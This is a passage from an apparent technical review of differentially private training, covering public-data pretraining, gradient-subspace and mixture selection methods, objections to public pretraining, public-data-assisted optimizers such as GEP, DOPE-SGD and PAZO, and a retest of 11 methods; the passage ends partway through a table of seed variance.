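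Last-layer training gives the most consistent results across datasets. On the first three datasets, it is 2 to 5 points less accurate than whole-model training, but it is 24 to 50 points more accurate on the others. It is still roughly 15 to 23 points less accurate than non-private training on four of the six datasets. Some of that gap may come from keeping the features fixed. Training only the last layer without privacy would test this.

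The ISIC 2018 result is worse than it looks. About two-thirds of the dataset's images show ordinary moles, so a classifier that always predicted an ordinary mole would score about 67%, and the private last layer learned almost nothing beyond making that prediction.

The very low whole-model scores are probably due more to the training settings than to whole-model training itself. Five epochs allow few updates on a small dataset. With batches of 1,000, for example, Oxford Pet's 3,680 training images would give only about 18 steps. Non-private training did well in the same number of epochs, but models learn more slowly under private training.

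Training a random 1% of the weights made the noise vector about ten times shorter but raised accuracy on Caltech 256 only from 30.6% to 31.6%, so the vector's length is not the main problem. A learning rate that is safe for the rest of the network may be too low for a new last layer to learn 257 classes in five epochs. Longer runs with separate learning rates would test this.

A larger ε also helps a great deal on these datasets. Bao and Bindschaedler fine-tuned a CLIP model with augmentation multiplicity:

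| Dataset | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech 256 | 80.4% | 89.7% | 92.0% | 93.2% |
| SUN397 | 72.7% | 76.0% | 78.1% | 79.5% |
| Oxford Pet | 72.2% | 82.1% | 85.8% | 88.2% |

Raising ε from 1 to 2 adds about 9 points on Caltech 256 and 10 on Oxford Pet, but would add almost nothing on CIFAR-10. The first two datasets have only about 100 images per class, so the classifier has much less data to average out the noise, even when the pretrained features are good.

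## Which public data to use, and objections to relying on it

Public data that poorly match the private task can be worse than using none. Gu, Kamath and Wu (2023), in *Choosing Public Datasets for Private Machine Learning via Gradient Subspace Distance*, trained a chest X-ray classifier privately using different public datasets. Without public data, the classifier reached an AUC of 64.9%. Another collection of chest X-rays raised this to 66.6%, while the everyday photographs in CIFAR-100 lowered it to 48.8%, slightly worse than random guessing.

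### Measuring how well a dataset fits

Gu and colleagues propose gradient subspace distance as a way to predict such results before training. It compares the directions in which private and public examples would change the same model:

1. Take one batch of private examples and one of public examples, and give them all random labels.
2. Compute every example's gradient at the model's starting weights.
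3. For each batch, find the k directions that account for most of its gradients.
4. Measure the angles θᵢ between the two sets of directions and compute √(k − Σcos²θᵢ).

The distance is 0 when both sets span the same subspace. With k = 2, two planes that share one direction and are 60 degrees apart in the other have a distance of √(2 − 1 − 0.25), or 0.87.

In the X-ray experiment, public images from the same collection as the private ones had the smallest distance, 0.15, and gave the best AUC, 69.0%. The distance was 0.36 for the second X-ray collection and 0.55 for CIFAR-100. This ranking covers only three datasets, but some theory also supports it. The experiment used public gradients to find the most useful directions in the private gradients. For convex losses, the error bound for that method has a term that grows with the square root of the number of parameters, and a smaller distance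 shrinks this term. The proof doesn't cover pretraining, but Gu and colleagues report that the distance also ranks datasets well there.

The measurement takes little computation. The ranking of datasets hardly changed during training, so one measurement at the start is enough. Small networks also gave the same ranking as large ones.

The basic procedure has no privacy guarantee, because it uses the gradients of one private batch without adding noise. Gu and colleagues expect the leak to be minimal, like that from hyperparameter tuning that is left out of the privacy accounting. They also describe a version that finds the private directions with differential privacy, but Chen and colleagues point out that Gu's group never tested it.

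### Selecting text that resembles the private text

A large public corpus contains both useful and irrelevant passages. Yu, Gopi and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Pre-training for Private Fine-tuning*, therefore select individual passages:

1. Train a classifier with DP-SGD to tell private text from random public text.
2. Score every public passage and keep those that look most like the private text.
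3. Pretrain a new model on the selected passages without noise.
4. Fine-tune it on the private data with DP-SGD.

Steps 2 and 3 use no extra privacy budget, because they need only public text and the output of a private classifier. In the main experiment, the private data were about 70,000 sequences of 256 tokens from Enron employees' emails, and the public data were OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. The classifier used ε = 0.7 at δ = 10⁻⁸, and the whole procedure used ε = 7.3 at δ = 10⁻⁷. These guarantees apply per sequence, so an employee who wrote hundreds of emails has much weaker protection.

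A model with 82 million parameters, pretrained on selected text, predicted the emails as well as a model with 124 million parameters and ordinary pretraining. The smaller size matters for a program that suggests words as people type, and Yu and colleagues report that the method has been used for a commercial text prediction model.

Selection helps small models most because they cannot make use of a whole corpus. A model with 21 million parameters learned as much from a random 15% of OpenWebText as from all of it. Chen and colleagues note that at 355 million parameters, pretraining on the selected 15% was no better than using everything, although it used far less text. Selection also helped less when fine-tuning was not private.

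### Learning a mixture of datasets

With several public datasets, one can also choose how much of each to use. Trying many mixtures would take a lot of computation and privacy budget. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published DP-MixMin, which learns the proportions directly.

The method trains a small proxy model on each public dataset, then blends the proxies' predictions and looks for the weights λᵢ that make the blend most accurate on private examples. Suppose an X-ray shows a disease, and one proxy gives the disease a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. Equal weights give a blended probability of 0.7, for a loss of −ln 0.7 = 0.36. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 raise the probability to 0.82 and lower the loss to 0.20.

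This loss is convex in the weights, and there are only as many weights as datasets. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of entries, so with 14 weights it is about 3.7 times the noise in one entry, while for the 11 million or so parameters of the network that Chen and colleagues later fine-tuned, it would be about 3,300 times. The final model then pretrains on the public datasets in the learned proportions, which assumes that proportions good for blending predictions are also good for blending training data. In theory this requires nearly perfect proxies, but in one test, training the proxies for one epoch gave similar results to training them for six.

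DP-MixMin divides the private records into two groups. It uses one, typically 10% to 30% of the data, to learn the mixture and the other for private fine-tuning. Since no record is in both groups, the total ε is the larger of the two stages' values instead of their sum. The split leaves less data for fine-tuning.

For the X-ray tests, the private task was to detect each of 14 conditions in images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The public sources were the 14 sets of labels in CheXpert, another X-ray collection. These are the average AUCs:

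| Pretraining | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 65.6% | 67.5% |
| All 14 sources equally | 67.0% | 68.7% | 70.1% |
| Best of several random mixtures | 66.7% | 68.4% | 69.8% |
| DP-MixMin | 70.7% | 71.9% | 72.9% |

At ε = 1, choosing the mixture added 3.7 points, slightly more than the 3.4 points from equal-weight pretraining. Making the mixing stage private lowered accuracy very little, since a non-private version that used all the data for both stages was less than a point better.

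The largest gain was for an enlarged heart, from 71.0% to 87.2% at ε = 1. CheXpert has a label for this condition, so a radiologist could have picked the right source without looking at private data. Chen and colleagues did not test hand-picked sources, which would be a harder baseline to beat than equal weights. But DP-MixMin also improved average results by 2 to 8 points for three conditions that have no counterpart in CheXpert, so matching labels cannot explain all of the gains. Gradient subspace distance would not help choose among the 14 sources, because they contain the same images and differ only in their labels, which that method replaces with random ones.

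In the Enron email experiment, the privacy guarantee covered everything a user had sent. The public sources were 16 parts of the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. At ε = 1, DP-MixMin reached a perplexity of 16.8 (lower means the model predicts text better). Weighting the sources equally gave 19.9 at ε = 1 and 18.2 even at ε = 5. Using 30% of the data to learn the mixture worked better than using 10%, so the choice of pretraining text mattered more here than the amount of fine-tuning data.

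The stated ε does not cover every choice made in the X-ray experiments. Chen and colleagues tuned the settings on one of the NIH tasks and used validation results on NIH images to decide when to stop pretraining.

### Pretraining on random images

Xinyu Tang and colleagues avoid choosing public data by pretraining on images that a program generates from random processes. They train the feature layers on these images, then train the last layer privately with the feature layers fixed, and finally fine-tune the whole network privately.

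Bao and Bindschaedler retested the method at ε = 1, using satellite images as an alternative for the first stage:

| Images for the first stage | CIFAR-10 | PathMNIST (tissue samples) |
|---|---|---|
| Random processes | 72.5% | 90.7% |
| Satellite images | 70.8% | 90.6% |

The CIFAR-10 result is 16 points above the 56.1% that a network starting from random weights reached with augmentation multiplicity, so much of the benefit of pretraining is available without any related photographs. By a standard measure of similarity, the random images were slightly closer to CIFAR-10 than the satellite images were, which may explain the difference of 1.7 points. On tissue samples, the two sets of images worked equally well.

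### Objections to public pretraining

Bao and Bindschaedler describe a tradeoff in which public data that more closely resemble the private data help more but are less clearly harmless to use. In the X-ray experiments, for example, Chen and colleagues also used MIMIC-CXR, a collection of de-identified hospital X-rays, as a public source. Researchers must complete a credentialing process and sign an agreement to get these "public" images, while anyone can download the "private" NIH ones.

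Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) make three objections to public pretraining in *Position*, which appeared at ICML in 2024.

**Public data can be sensitive.** People post information for one purpose without agreeing to others, and some information reaches the web without their knowledge. A model can memorise this material, and private fine-tuning gives the pretraining data "absolutely no privacy". People who hear that a model preserves privacy will expect it not to reveal their phone number. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that calling such models private is misleading, and that leaks could reduce trust in differential privacy even where it covers all the data, as in a census.

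The first two premises are well supported. GPT-2 could reproduce the phone number, postal address and email address of a man whose details had appeared alongside technical documents. Its training data also included a long chat transcript that the participants probably didn't know was online. Carefully labelled datasets have similar problems. ImageNet, for example, includes photographs of children and nudity. The premise about expectations is harder to establish, and Tramèr and colleagues argue for it mainly through examples.

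Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can spread public information much further, even if one could say that the person who published it caused the leak. They compare this to gathering someone's scattered details and posting them together, which does harm even if each detail was already public.

**Benchmarks are too easy.** Pretraining helps most when the public and private data are similar, and in the usual benchmarks they are very similar. ImageNet contains every class in CIFAR-10, and CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 96.2%. If real private data are less like web data, these benchmarks overstate how much pretraining will help. They also make it hard to tell whether an improvement comes from better private training or a better pretrained model.

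Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether public data represent real sensitive tasks well, calling the two possibilities "Transfermania" (they do) and "Privacyland" (they don't). As evidence for Privacyland, they cite a large image model that scored 85.7% on ImageNet without training on it but only 59.6% on a medical test, where guessing would score about 50%.

**Large models may require people to send their data to a server.** The best results with differentially private training come from large pretrained models. If a model is too large to run on a phone, both its users and the people whose data it trains on have to send their messages or photographs to a server. Differential privacy doesn't hide training records from whoever runs that server. Stronger protection for people in the training data can therefore leave the model's users with less confidentiality.

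This argument depends on the size of the model, and Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge the later interest in capable models that run on users' own devices. Selective pretraining partly answers the argument by making small models more accurate. Protected hardware, which Google uses to train Gboard's models, is another partial answer, although Tramèr and colleagues consider its security and capacity limited.

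### Licensed, synthetic and distant data

Using licensed or consented data partly answers the objection about sensitive data. An open licence permits copying a text, but the text may still contain a third person's address. Consent is stronger if people understand what they are agreeing to. As Tramèr and colleagues point out, someone who shares data to "improve this product" may expect the developer to see it, but not every other user. Chen and colleagues showed that openly licensed text can support private fine-tuning, but they did not compare it with ordinary web text, so the accuracy lost by avoiding the open web is still unknown.

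Synthetic data can address the same objection more completely if the images come from random processes, because such images contain no information about anyone. A generator trained on web photographs may have memorised some of them, so its images lack this advantage. But pretraining on random images gives much lower accuracy than pretraining on web images. On ImageNet, it reached 39.4% at ε = 8, almost the same as the 39.2% that Sander and colleagues got from random weights. Pretraining on 4 billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1.

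Tests on distant domains, which address the objection about benchmarks, have had mixed results so far. Tramèr and colleagues cite later work by Leonard Berrada and colleagues, who pretrained on general image collections and came close to the best non-private results on chest X-rays. This favours Transfermania, but without a model trained privately from scratch for comparison, it is hard to tell how much pretraining contributed. Chen and colleagues include that baseline, but their public data were also chest X-rays. Bao and Bindschaedler's results on skin lesions, described earlier, were poor.

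The Enron experiments give more encouraging evidence of the value of private data. A 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 without fine-tuning predicted the emails less accurately than much smaller models that Yu and colleagues fine-tuned with differential privacy, so the smaller models had learned something from the emails that GPT-2 had not learned from the web.

### Private training at both stages

Pretraining the model itself with differential privacy also answers the objection about sensitive data, subject to the limits already described for repeated text. For images, Bao and Bindschaedler describe DP-Cap, which learns privately from captioned web pictures and produces much better features than earlier private models. For text, Noor and colleagues also compared the accuracy of VaultGemma and ordinary models in their November 2026 study of leakage. The table gives accuracy at sorting news articles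 into four topics and on MNLI, which has three possible answers:

| Model | Task | No privacy in fine-tuning | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | News topics | 90.7% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 83.9% |
| VaultGemma 1B | MNLI | 59.9% | 36.3% | 36.7% | 37.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | News topics | 92.6% | 87.1% | 87.2% | 87.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | MNLI | 87.2% | 78.9% | 79.2% | 79.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | News topics | 91.6% | 85.8% | 86.0% | 86.2% |
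| Gemma 3 1B | MNLI | 80.6% | 72.0% | 72.4% | 72.9% |

Before fine-tuning adds any noise, VaultGemma scores 27 points below Gemma 2 on MNLI. Gemma 2 has about twice as many parameters, so privacy doesn't account for the whole difference. Gemma 3 1B is the same size as VaultGemma and scores 21 points higher, which is a better estimate of the accuracy lost to private pretraining, though it still doesn't isolate the effect of privacy.

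Private fine-tuning at ε = 8 then lowers VaultGemma's MNLI accuracy by another 22 points, compared with about 8 for each of the other two. VaultGemma ends up at 37.7%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. On news topics, an easier task, it loses 7 points and the others lose about 5.

Llama 3.2 1B, which had ordinary pretraining, lost even more accuracy on MNLI than VaultGemma, falling from 79.5% to 48.3% at ε = 8, so these results don't show that private pretraining makes private fine-tuning harder. Training settings may matter more. VaultGemma scored 83.3% on news topics in the table, where settings were chosen for each model, but only 47.8% at ε = 5 in the leakage tests described earlier, which used the same settings for every model. Raising ε from 3 to 8 added at most 1.4 points to any score in the table, so better settings look like a more promising way to reduce the loss than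 a weaker privacy guarantee.

Private pretraining also does not protect the fine-tuning data. In the leakage tests, Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without differential privacy, and it revealed 46% of the email addresses and phone numbers that appeared 50 times in that data.

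## Using public data during private training

Pretraining uses public data before private training begins. A small public dataset can also help during private training, because its gradients need no added noise. At each step, the program can use these gradients to estimate which directions matter, how large each parameter's gradient tends to be, or the private gradient itself.

Anyone with a suitable public dataset could also pretrain on it before private training. The fairest baseline for these methods is therefore DP-SGD starting from a model pretrained on the same public examples, but most of the main published comparisons omit it.

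### Directions from public gradients

Zhou, Wu and Banerjee (2020), in *Bypassing the Ambient Dimension*, keep only the part of each noisy gradient that lies in a subspace estimated from public data. At every step, the program computes the gradients of the public examples, finds the k directions that account for most of them, and stores these as the columns of a matrix V. It then replaces the noisy gradient by

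g̃ ← VVᵀg̃.

Projecting the noisy gradient onto a k-dimensional subspace is post-processing, so σ and ε stay the same. The projection shortens the noise vector from s√d to s√k, a factor of √(k/d). The network in the experiments had about 25,000 parameters (d), so k = 50 makes the noise vector about 22 times shorter.

However, projection also discards any part of the true gradient outside the subspace. Suppose the average clipped gradient has length 1 and the subspace captures 80% of its squared length. The squared error is then ks² + 0.2 for the projected gradient and ds² for DP-SGD. Projection has the smaller error only if s is above 0.0028. A larger ε allows a smaller s, so projection should help only when ε is small.

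Zhou and colleagues' results fit this prediction. They trained on 10,000 private images and used 100 others as the public set. Projection beat DP-SGD at ε of 0.42 or less on MNIST and 0.72 or less on Fashion-MNIST, but did worse at larger values. Projecting onto random directions mostly didn't help, even with k = 800. The main comparison doesn't include a model pretrained on the 100 public images. Zhou and colleagues consider 100 images too few to train an accurate classifier, but even a poor classifier may be a better starting point than random weights.

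The 22-fold reduction also overstates the benefit, because projection removes noise only from directions where it may do little harm.

Gradient embedding perturbation (GEP), from Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Let Privacy Overbill Utility*, keeps the part of the gradient outside the subspace. It splits each example's gradient into an embedding wᵢ = Vᵀgᵢ, with k entries, and a residual rᵢ = gᵢ − Vwᵢ. It clips the two parts separately and computes

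g̃ = (1/B) · [ V(Σ clip(wᵢ, C₁) + √2·σC₁z₁) + Σ clip(rᵢ, C₂) + √2·σC₂z₂ ],

where z₁ and z₂ are standard Gaussian noise with k and d entries. The factor √2 pays for releasing two vectors per example. The residual still receives noise in every parameter, but residuals are short, so C₂ can be small. In the experiments, the clipping norm was 10 for ordinary gradients and 2 for residuals. If C₁ is also 10 and k is 1,000, the noise vector for their network of about 270,000 parameters is 3.4 times shorter than in DP-SGD.

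The public set consisted of 2,000 ImageNet images with random labels. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 43.6% | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| Projection without the residual | 50.3% | 59.5% | 63.0% |
| GEP | 59.7% | 70.1% | 74.9% |

Keeping the residual accounts for more than half of the gain. On MNIST, projection without it did worse than DP-SGD at every ε.

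This table also lacks a pretraining baseline, but another of their experiments allows a rough comparison. GEP reached 94.8% at ε = 2 when applied to features that a network had learned from unlabelled ImageNet pictures. Tramèr and Boneh had reached 92.7% at the same ε with features of that kind. If the features were comparable, GEP added about 2 points to pretraining, far less than the 16 points it added when training started from random weights. GEP's 74.9% at ε = 8 is also below the 81.4% that De and colleagues later reached without any public data.

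### A subspace that changes during training

Both methods recompute the public gradients as the model changes but keep the same public examples. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *PE-SGD* that using fixed examples limits how well the subspace can follow the private gradients. They use an evolutionary strategy to update the subspace while fine-tuning language models.

A summary of *PE-SGD* on the site Paper Notes describes the steps. The pretrained model first writes about 200 synthetic texts. If the columns of G are their gradients and h is the average private gradient, the combination of synthetic gradients closest to h has the coefficients

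z = (GᵀG)⁻¹Gᵀh.

The program limits each private example's contribution to z, adds noise to the 200 coefficients, and updates the model with Gz. It then picks texts with probability proportional to the size of their noisy coefficients, and the updated model generates variations of these texts for the next step.

The pretrained model generates the synthetic texts, so fine-tuning that model with ordinary DP-SGD serves as the pretraining baseline. For 400 private medical abstracts at ε = 1, the summary gives a loss of 2.37 for DP-SGD, 2.25 for projection onto a fixed set of synthetic texts, and 2.20 for the full method, which also changes the texts. If these figures are right, most of the gain came from projection, and changing the texts added a little more. The advantage over DP-SGD narrows with more private examples.

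### Scale and curvature

Public gradients can also provide the per-parameter scaling that privacy noise destroys in Adam. AdaDPS, which Tian Li and colleagues proposed in 2022, divides each private gradient by a public estimate a of the typical gradient size, entry by entry, before clipping:

g̃ = (1/B) · [ Σ clip(gᵢ/a, C) + N(0, σ²C²I) ].

Suppose an example's gradient is (0.1, 10) and C = 1. Ordinary clipping gives (0.01, 1), so even modest noise can obscure the first entry. If the public estimate is also (0.1, 10), dividing each entry by its estimate gives (1, 1) and clipping then gives (0.71, 0.71), so both entries are equally large relative to the noise.

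The public data may matter less here than the scaling itself, since DP² nearly matched public-data scaling on IMDB without public data.

Ehsan Amid and colleagues (2022) use the shape of the public loss. Their method is a form of mirror descent, in which each step minimises

η⟨g̃, θ⟩ + D(θ, θ_t),

where D is the gap between the public loss at θ and its straight-line approximation from the current parameters θ_t. Where the public loss curves steeply, D grows quickly and the step is short. If the public loss is quadratic with curvature matrix H, the update becomes θ ← θ − ηH⁻¹g̃. A direction with curvature 100 then receives a hundredth of the noise that a direction with curvature 1 does.

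Solving this problem at every step takes too much computation for a large network, so the practical version mixes the two gradients:

θ ← θ − η[αg̃ + (1 − α)∇f_pub(θ)],

where f_pub is the public loss and α usually falls during training. This version is much closer to training on both datasets at once than to correcting for curvature.

For linear regression, the correction is simple enough to compute exactly. *Enhancing Differentially Private Linear Regression via Public Second-Moment* (Cao and Zhang, 2025) multiplies each private input by Σ_pub^(−1/2), where Σ_pub is the average of xxᵀ over the public inputs x. It then adds noise once to the regression's summary statistics instead of using DP-SGD. The multiplication makes the inputs about equally spread in every direction, so clipping distorts them less and the noisy matrix in those statistics is safer to invert. The paper reports better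 results than methods that use only private data. But its theory requires somewhat more public examples than there are input variables, and in its setting those examples have labels, so ordinary regression on the public examples alone would also be possible. That is a harder baseline to beat than the private-only methods.

### Measuring private gradients from a public one

DOPE-SGD, introduced by Milad Nasr and colleagues in 2023, clips the difference between each private gradient and the average public gradient g_pub:

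g̃ = g_pub + (1/B) · [ Σ clip(gᵢ − g_pub, C) + N(0, σ²C²I) ].

Subtracting a public gradient from each private gradient before clipping can allow a smaller clipping norm C, and therefore less noise. For example, suppose two private gradients are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the public gradient is (9.5, 0). Ordinary DP-SGD needs a C of about 10 to avoid clipping the private gradients. Their differences from the public gradient are (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), so a C of 1.12 is enough, and the noise is about nine times smaller. The usual privacy accountant still applies.

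Real gradients are rarely this well aligned. If individual gradients differ from their average by much more than the average's length, subtracting the average hardly shortens them. DOPE-SGD can still help in that case because g_pub enters the update without noise. When C is very small, the method approaches ordinary training on the public set.

### Loss values instead of gradients

Gong and Li (2025), in *Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Public Data*, avoid private gradients altogether. Zeroth-order methods estimate a slope by moving the parameters a small distance λ forwards and backwards along a random direction u and comparing the losses. The private version is

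g̃ = [ (1/B) Σ clip((fᵢ(θ + λu) − fᵢ(θ − λu))/(2λ), C) + z ] · u,

where fᵢ is the loss on example i and z is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σC/B. The program needs no per-example gradients, and the noise affects only the step along u. The weakness is that one random direction typically captures only about 1/√d of the gradient's length, or 1/3,300 for a network with 11 million parameters.

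Gong and Li's method, PAZO, uses public gradients to make better use of each comparison. It has three versions:

- PAZO-M mixes the estimate with a public gradient, using αg_pub + (1 − α)g̃.
- PAZO-P picks u from the subspace spanned by the gradients of a few public batches, typically three to ten.
- PAZO-S tries a step along each of several public gradients, adds noise to the resulting private losses and takes the step with the lowest one. It also considers a slightly perturbed copy of the best step.

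The convergence bounds for PAZO-P and PAZO-S do not depend on d, but they include an error from the mismatch between public and private gradients, which more private data cannot remove. In the experiments, a poorer match lowered accuracy. Making the classes in the public CIFAR-10 images much less balanced lowered the three versions' accuracy by 4.6 to 7.2 points at ε = 1.

PAZO is also fast. Gong and Li report that PAZO-M's steps are up to 16 times faster than GEP's. On CIFAR-10, PAZO-M takes about an eighth as long as DP-SGD, and it takes half as long when fine-tuning RoBERTa on MNLI.

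### How much the private data adds

Gong and Li also trained models on the public examples alone, which makes their results especially useful. These are the accuracies at ε = 1:

| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | IMDB | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of public examples | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 300 |
| Public examples only | 66.1% | 27.1% | 68.4% | 60.8% |
| DP-SGD | 50.8% | 31.4% | 69.9% | 63.5% |
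| GEP | 50.7% | 30.5% | 74.0% | failed |
| Mirror descent | 67.8% | 34.2% | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| DOPE-SGD | 70.9% | 32.5% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| PAZO-M | 71.3% | 30.7% | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| PAZO-P | 69.0% | 31.0% | 73.2% | 69.8% |
| PAZO-S | 70.2% | 30.6% | 73.8% | 68.9% |

The public images came from the same datasets as the private ones. For IMDB, the public texts were Amazon reviews, and for MNLI they were sentence pairs from SNLI.

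On CIFAR-10, PAZO-M beats DP-SGD by 20.5 points, but the reported results don't include a model fully trained on the public images and then trained further with DP-SGD. Training on the public images alone reaches 66.1% accuracy. With a low enough learning rate, continuing with DP-SGD would keep at least that accuracy, so PAZO-M would lead by about 5 points at most. On the other three tasks, the best method beats public-only training by 7 to 9 points.

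The comparison has other weaknesses. Each result comes from a single run, and all the private methods used batches of 64, which are very small for DP-SGD. On Tiny-ImageNet at ε = 2, DP-SGD reached 38.0% and beat every method that used public data. GEP may have done poorly because Gong and Li gave it at most 128 public examples per step, while Yu and colleagues used 2,000. Every result in the CIFAR-10 column is also below the 72.5% that Bao and Bindschaedler got at ε = 1 by pretraining on random images, although the networks differ.

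PAZO's accuracy barely depends on ε. On CIFAR-10, PAZO-M scored 70.9% at ε = 0.1 and 70.5% at ε = 3, while DOPE-SGD rose from 64.8% to 72.9%. Gong and Li present this stability as an advantage under strict privacy. It could also mean that PAZO learns little from the private images.

A rough calculation suggests that the private images contribute little to PAZO-S. With batches of 64 and 100 epochs, Sander and colleagues' approximation gives σ ≈ 17 at ε = 0.1. With three public gradients to choose from, the noise on each average loss has a standard deviation of about 0.53C, or at least 0.27 for the values of C tested. A single small step usually changes the loss by much less, so the choice among gradients is close to random. PAZO-S would then be little more than training on public data with some extra randomness. Gong and Li note that their public-only models overfitted severely, and the randomness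 may have reduced this overfitting. Comparing PAZO-S with a run in which the public gradients are chosen at random would show how much the private images contribute.

### Adding noise only once

Nishikawa, Takakura and Hasegawa (2026), in *Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise*, replace private training with a single calculation. They use a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the parameters of another network. One part of it, φ₁, turns each of the N private examples into a short vector. The program clips these vectors, averages them and adds noise:

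E = (1/N) Σ clip(φ₁(xᵢ), C) + N(0, s²I).

Another part, φ₂, turns E into the finished model's parameters. Both parts are trained beforehand on many public datasets. For each dataset, the hypernetwork generates a model, and training updates the hypernetwork to reduce that model's loss on the dataset. This training includes the same kind of noise, so the hypernetwork learns to handle it.

For ε below 1, the privacy proof requires s = C√(8·ln(1.25/δ))/(εN). With 128 private examples, ε = 0.9 and δ = 10⁻⁵, s is 0.084C. If E has 100 entries, the noise vector has length 0.84C, which is large compared with the average it is added to, whose length is at most C. The program adds this noise only once.

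Nishikawa and colleagues used the method to produce LoRA corrections for a diffusion model, including some based on only 128 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2. They report a lower FID than for DP-SGD and other methods guided by public data. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones. The comparison doesn't show how much the private images helped, because the hypernetwork had already learned from a large public collection. A correction trained only on that collection would be a useful baseline.

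The approach seems best suited to very small private datasets. More private examples reduce the noise in E, but they don't expand the range of models that the hypernetwork learned to produce from public data.

### Limits on what public samples can add

Andrew Lowy and colleagues (2023) proved how much public data can help in the worst case. Their results cover estimating an average and training with a convex loss. Suppose there are n samples in total, m of them public, all from the same distribution. For an average of d numbers, the best possible squared error, ignoring constants and logarithms, is the smaller of

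1/m and d/(ε²n²) + 1/n.

A simple strategy achieves the smaller value by either using only the public samples or treating all the samples as private. No method can improve on the better of these two options by more than a constant or logarithmic factor on every problem of this kind.

For d = 1 million, n = 50,000 and ε = 1, private estimation has an error of about 0.00042. Using only the public samples gives a lower error once there are more than about 2,400 of them. Near that point, a weighted average of the two estimates can roughly halve the error. Lowy and colleagues developed methods that achieve such constant-factor gains, which can still be worthwhile in practice.

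Ganesh and colleagues' example, in which public and private data together did far better than either alone, is consistent with this limit because it concerns one specially constructed loss, while the limit applies to the hardest problem in a class. To do much better, methods that use public data during training also need the problem to have helpful structure, such as gradients that lie mostly along a few directions.

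Zhou and colleagues prove an error bound for projection that uses that structure. The privacy error depends on k instead of d, and a second error term shrinks as the public set grows. The public set needs to grow only with the logarithm of d if the leading directions remain clearly stronger than the rest, but it may have to grow in proportion to nε if they become less distinct during training. For 50,000 private images at ε = 1, that could mean tens of thousands of public images, which might be enough to train an accurate model without the private data.

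## Whether the reported gains hold up, and who bears the remaining cost

The people who introduced the methods reported most of the accuracy gains described so far, and they also chose the datasets, baselines and number of runs. Bao and Bindschaedler tested how many such gains hold up outside the original experiments. Their retests supplied several of the figures given earlier for augmentation, clipping and fine-tuning.

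### Eleven methods retested

They searched work from 2020 onwards for methods that used DP-SGD on images and were claimed to give the best results to date. They picked 11 that covered different lines of research and either had public code or were simple to implement. Because the sample was not random, the share that passed is weak evidence about private training research as a whole.

Bao and Bindschaedler first reran each method in its original setting, then tried many of them with other datasets, networks or values of ε. For training from scratch, they mostly used a 16-layer Wide-ResNet at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, with batches of 4,096, C = 1, 200 epochs and three runs. They used the same software throughout because De and colleagues' recipe differs in accuracy by 1 to 2 points between two common programming frameworks.

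To judge whether a gain was real, they used a paired t-test. It takes the difference between the new method and the baseline in each of n pairs of runs, and computes

t = (mean difference) / (s/√n),

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose a method beats its baseline by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points in three pairs. Then t is 3.5 and the p-value is 0.07, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05 even though the method won every time. They also computed an effect size, which is the difference in mean accuracy divided by the standard deviation between runs.

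All 11 methods matched their published results in the original settings, but only seven kept their gains in new ones:

| Method | Gain held up | Effect size | Training time (plain DP-SGD = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batches with more noise | yes | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Changed layer order | yes | 5.3 | 1.04 |
| Augmentation multiplicity | yes | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| DP-Mix | yes | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Scattering features | yes | 9.8 | 0.12, without computing the features |
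| Pretraining on random images | yes | 46.8 | 10.9 |
| Training the largest 1% of convolution weights | yes | 0.4 | 8.1 |
| ScaleNorm | no | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Mixed ghost clipping | no | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Automatic clipping | no | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| Training the first and last layers | no | −21.1 | 0.3 |

The four failures had different causes:

- ScaleNorm added about a point to the standard network but lowered accuracy once the network had the best layer order.
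- Mixed ghost clipping, a memory-saving way to clip, owed its published record to a strong pretrained network, and ordinary clipping did as well or better with such networks.
- Automatic clipping was no more accurate than standard clipping, although it does reduce tuning.
- Training the first and last layers had worked for one type of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but with a vision transformer it was no better than training the last layer alone.

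The two groups are less clearly separated than the verdict suggests. Training the largest 1% of convolution weights counts as a success, yet its gain on CIFAR-10 was far from significant (p = 0.67), and it did much worse than last-layer training on three other datasets. ScaleNorm had a larger effect size, but three runs were too few to tell whether it helps. By the study's rule of thumb, reliably detecting an effect of size e takes about 16/e² runs, or 13 for ScaleNorm. The retest of DP-Mix was also not independent, because Bao is an author of both papers. The evidence is strongest for layer order, augmentation multiplicity, scattering features and pretraining on random images, and for large batches, which many other research groups have found to help.

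The methods also differ greatly in how much they slow training. Augmentation multiplicity made training 11 times slower than plain DP-SGD and 94 times slower than ordinary training, while changing the layer order added 4% to training time.

None of the 11 original papers included the privacy loss from hyperparameter tuning in ε, and only two used separate validation data for tuning. The retest covered only image data and mostly used one network. It left out low-pass filters, DiSK, correlated noise and adaptive sigmoid clipping. The evidence for these methods' reported gains still comes largely from the papers that introduced them.

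### How much luck can contribute

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. It determines the initial weights and the batches, and in DP-SGD also the noise. The 500 runs per setting that Bao and Bindschaedler did on CIFAR-10, whose mean accuracies appeared earlier, differed only in the seed:

| | No privacy | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, standard deviation (points) | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
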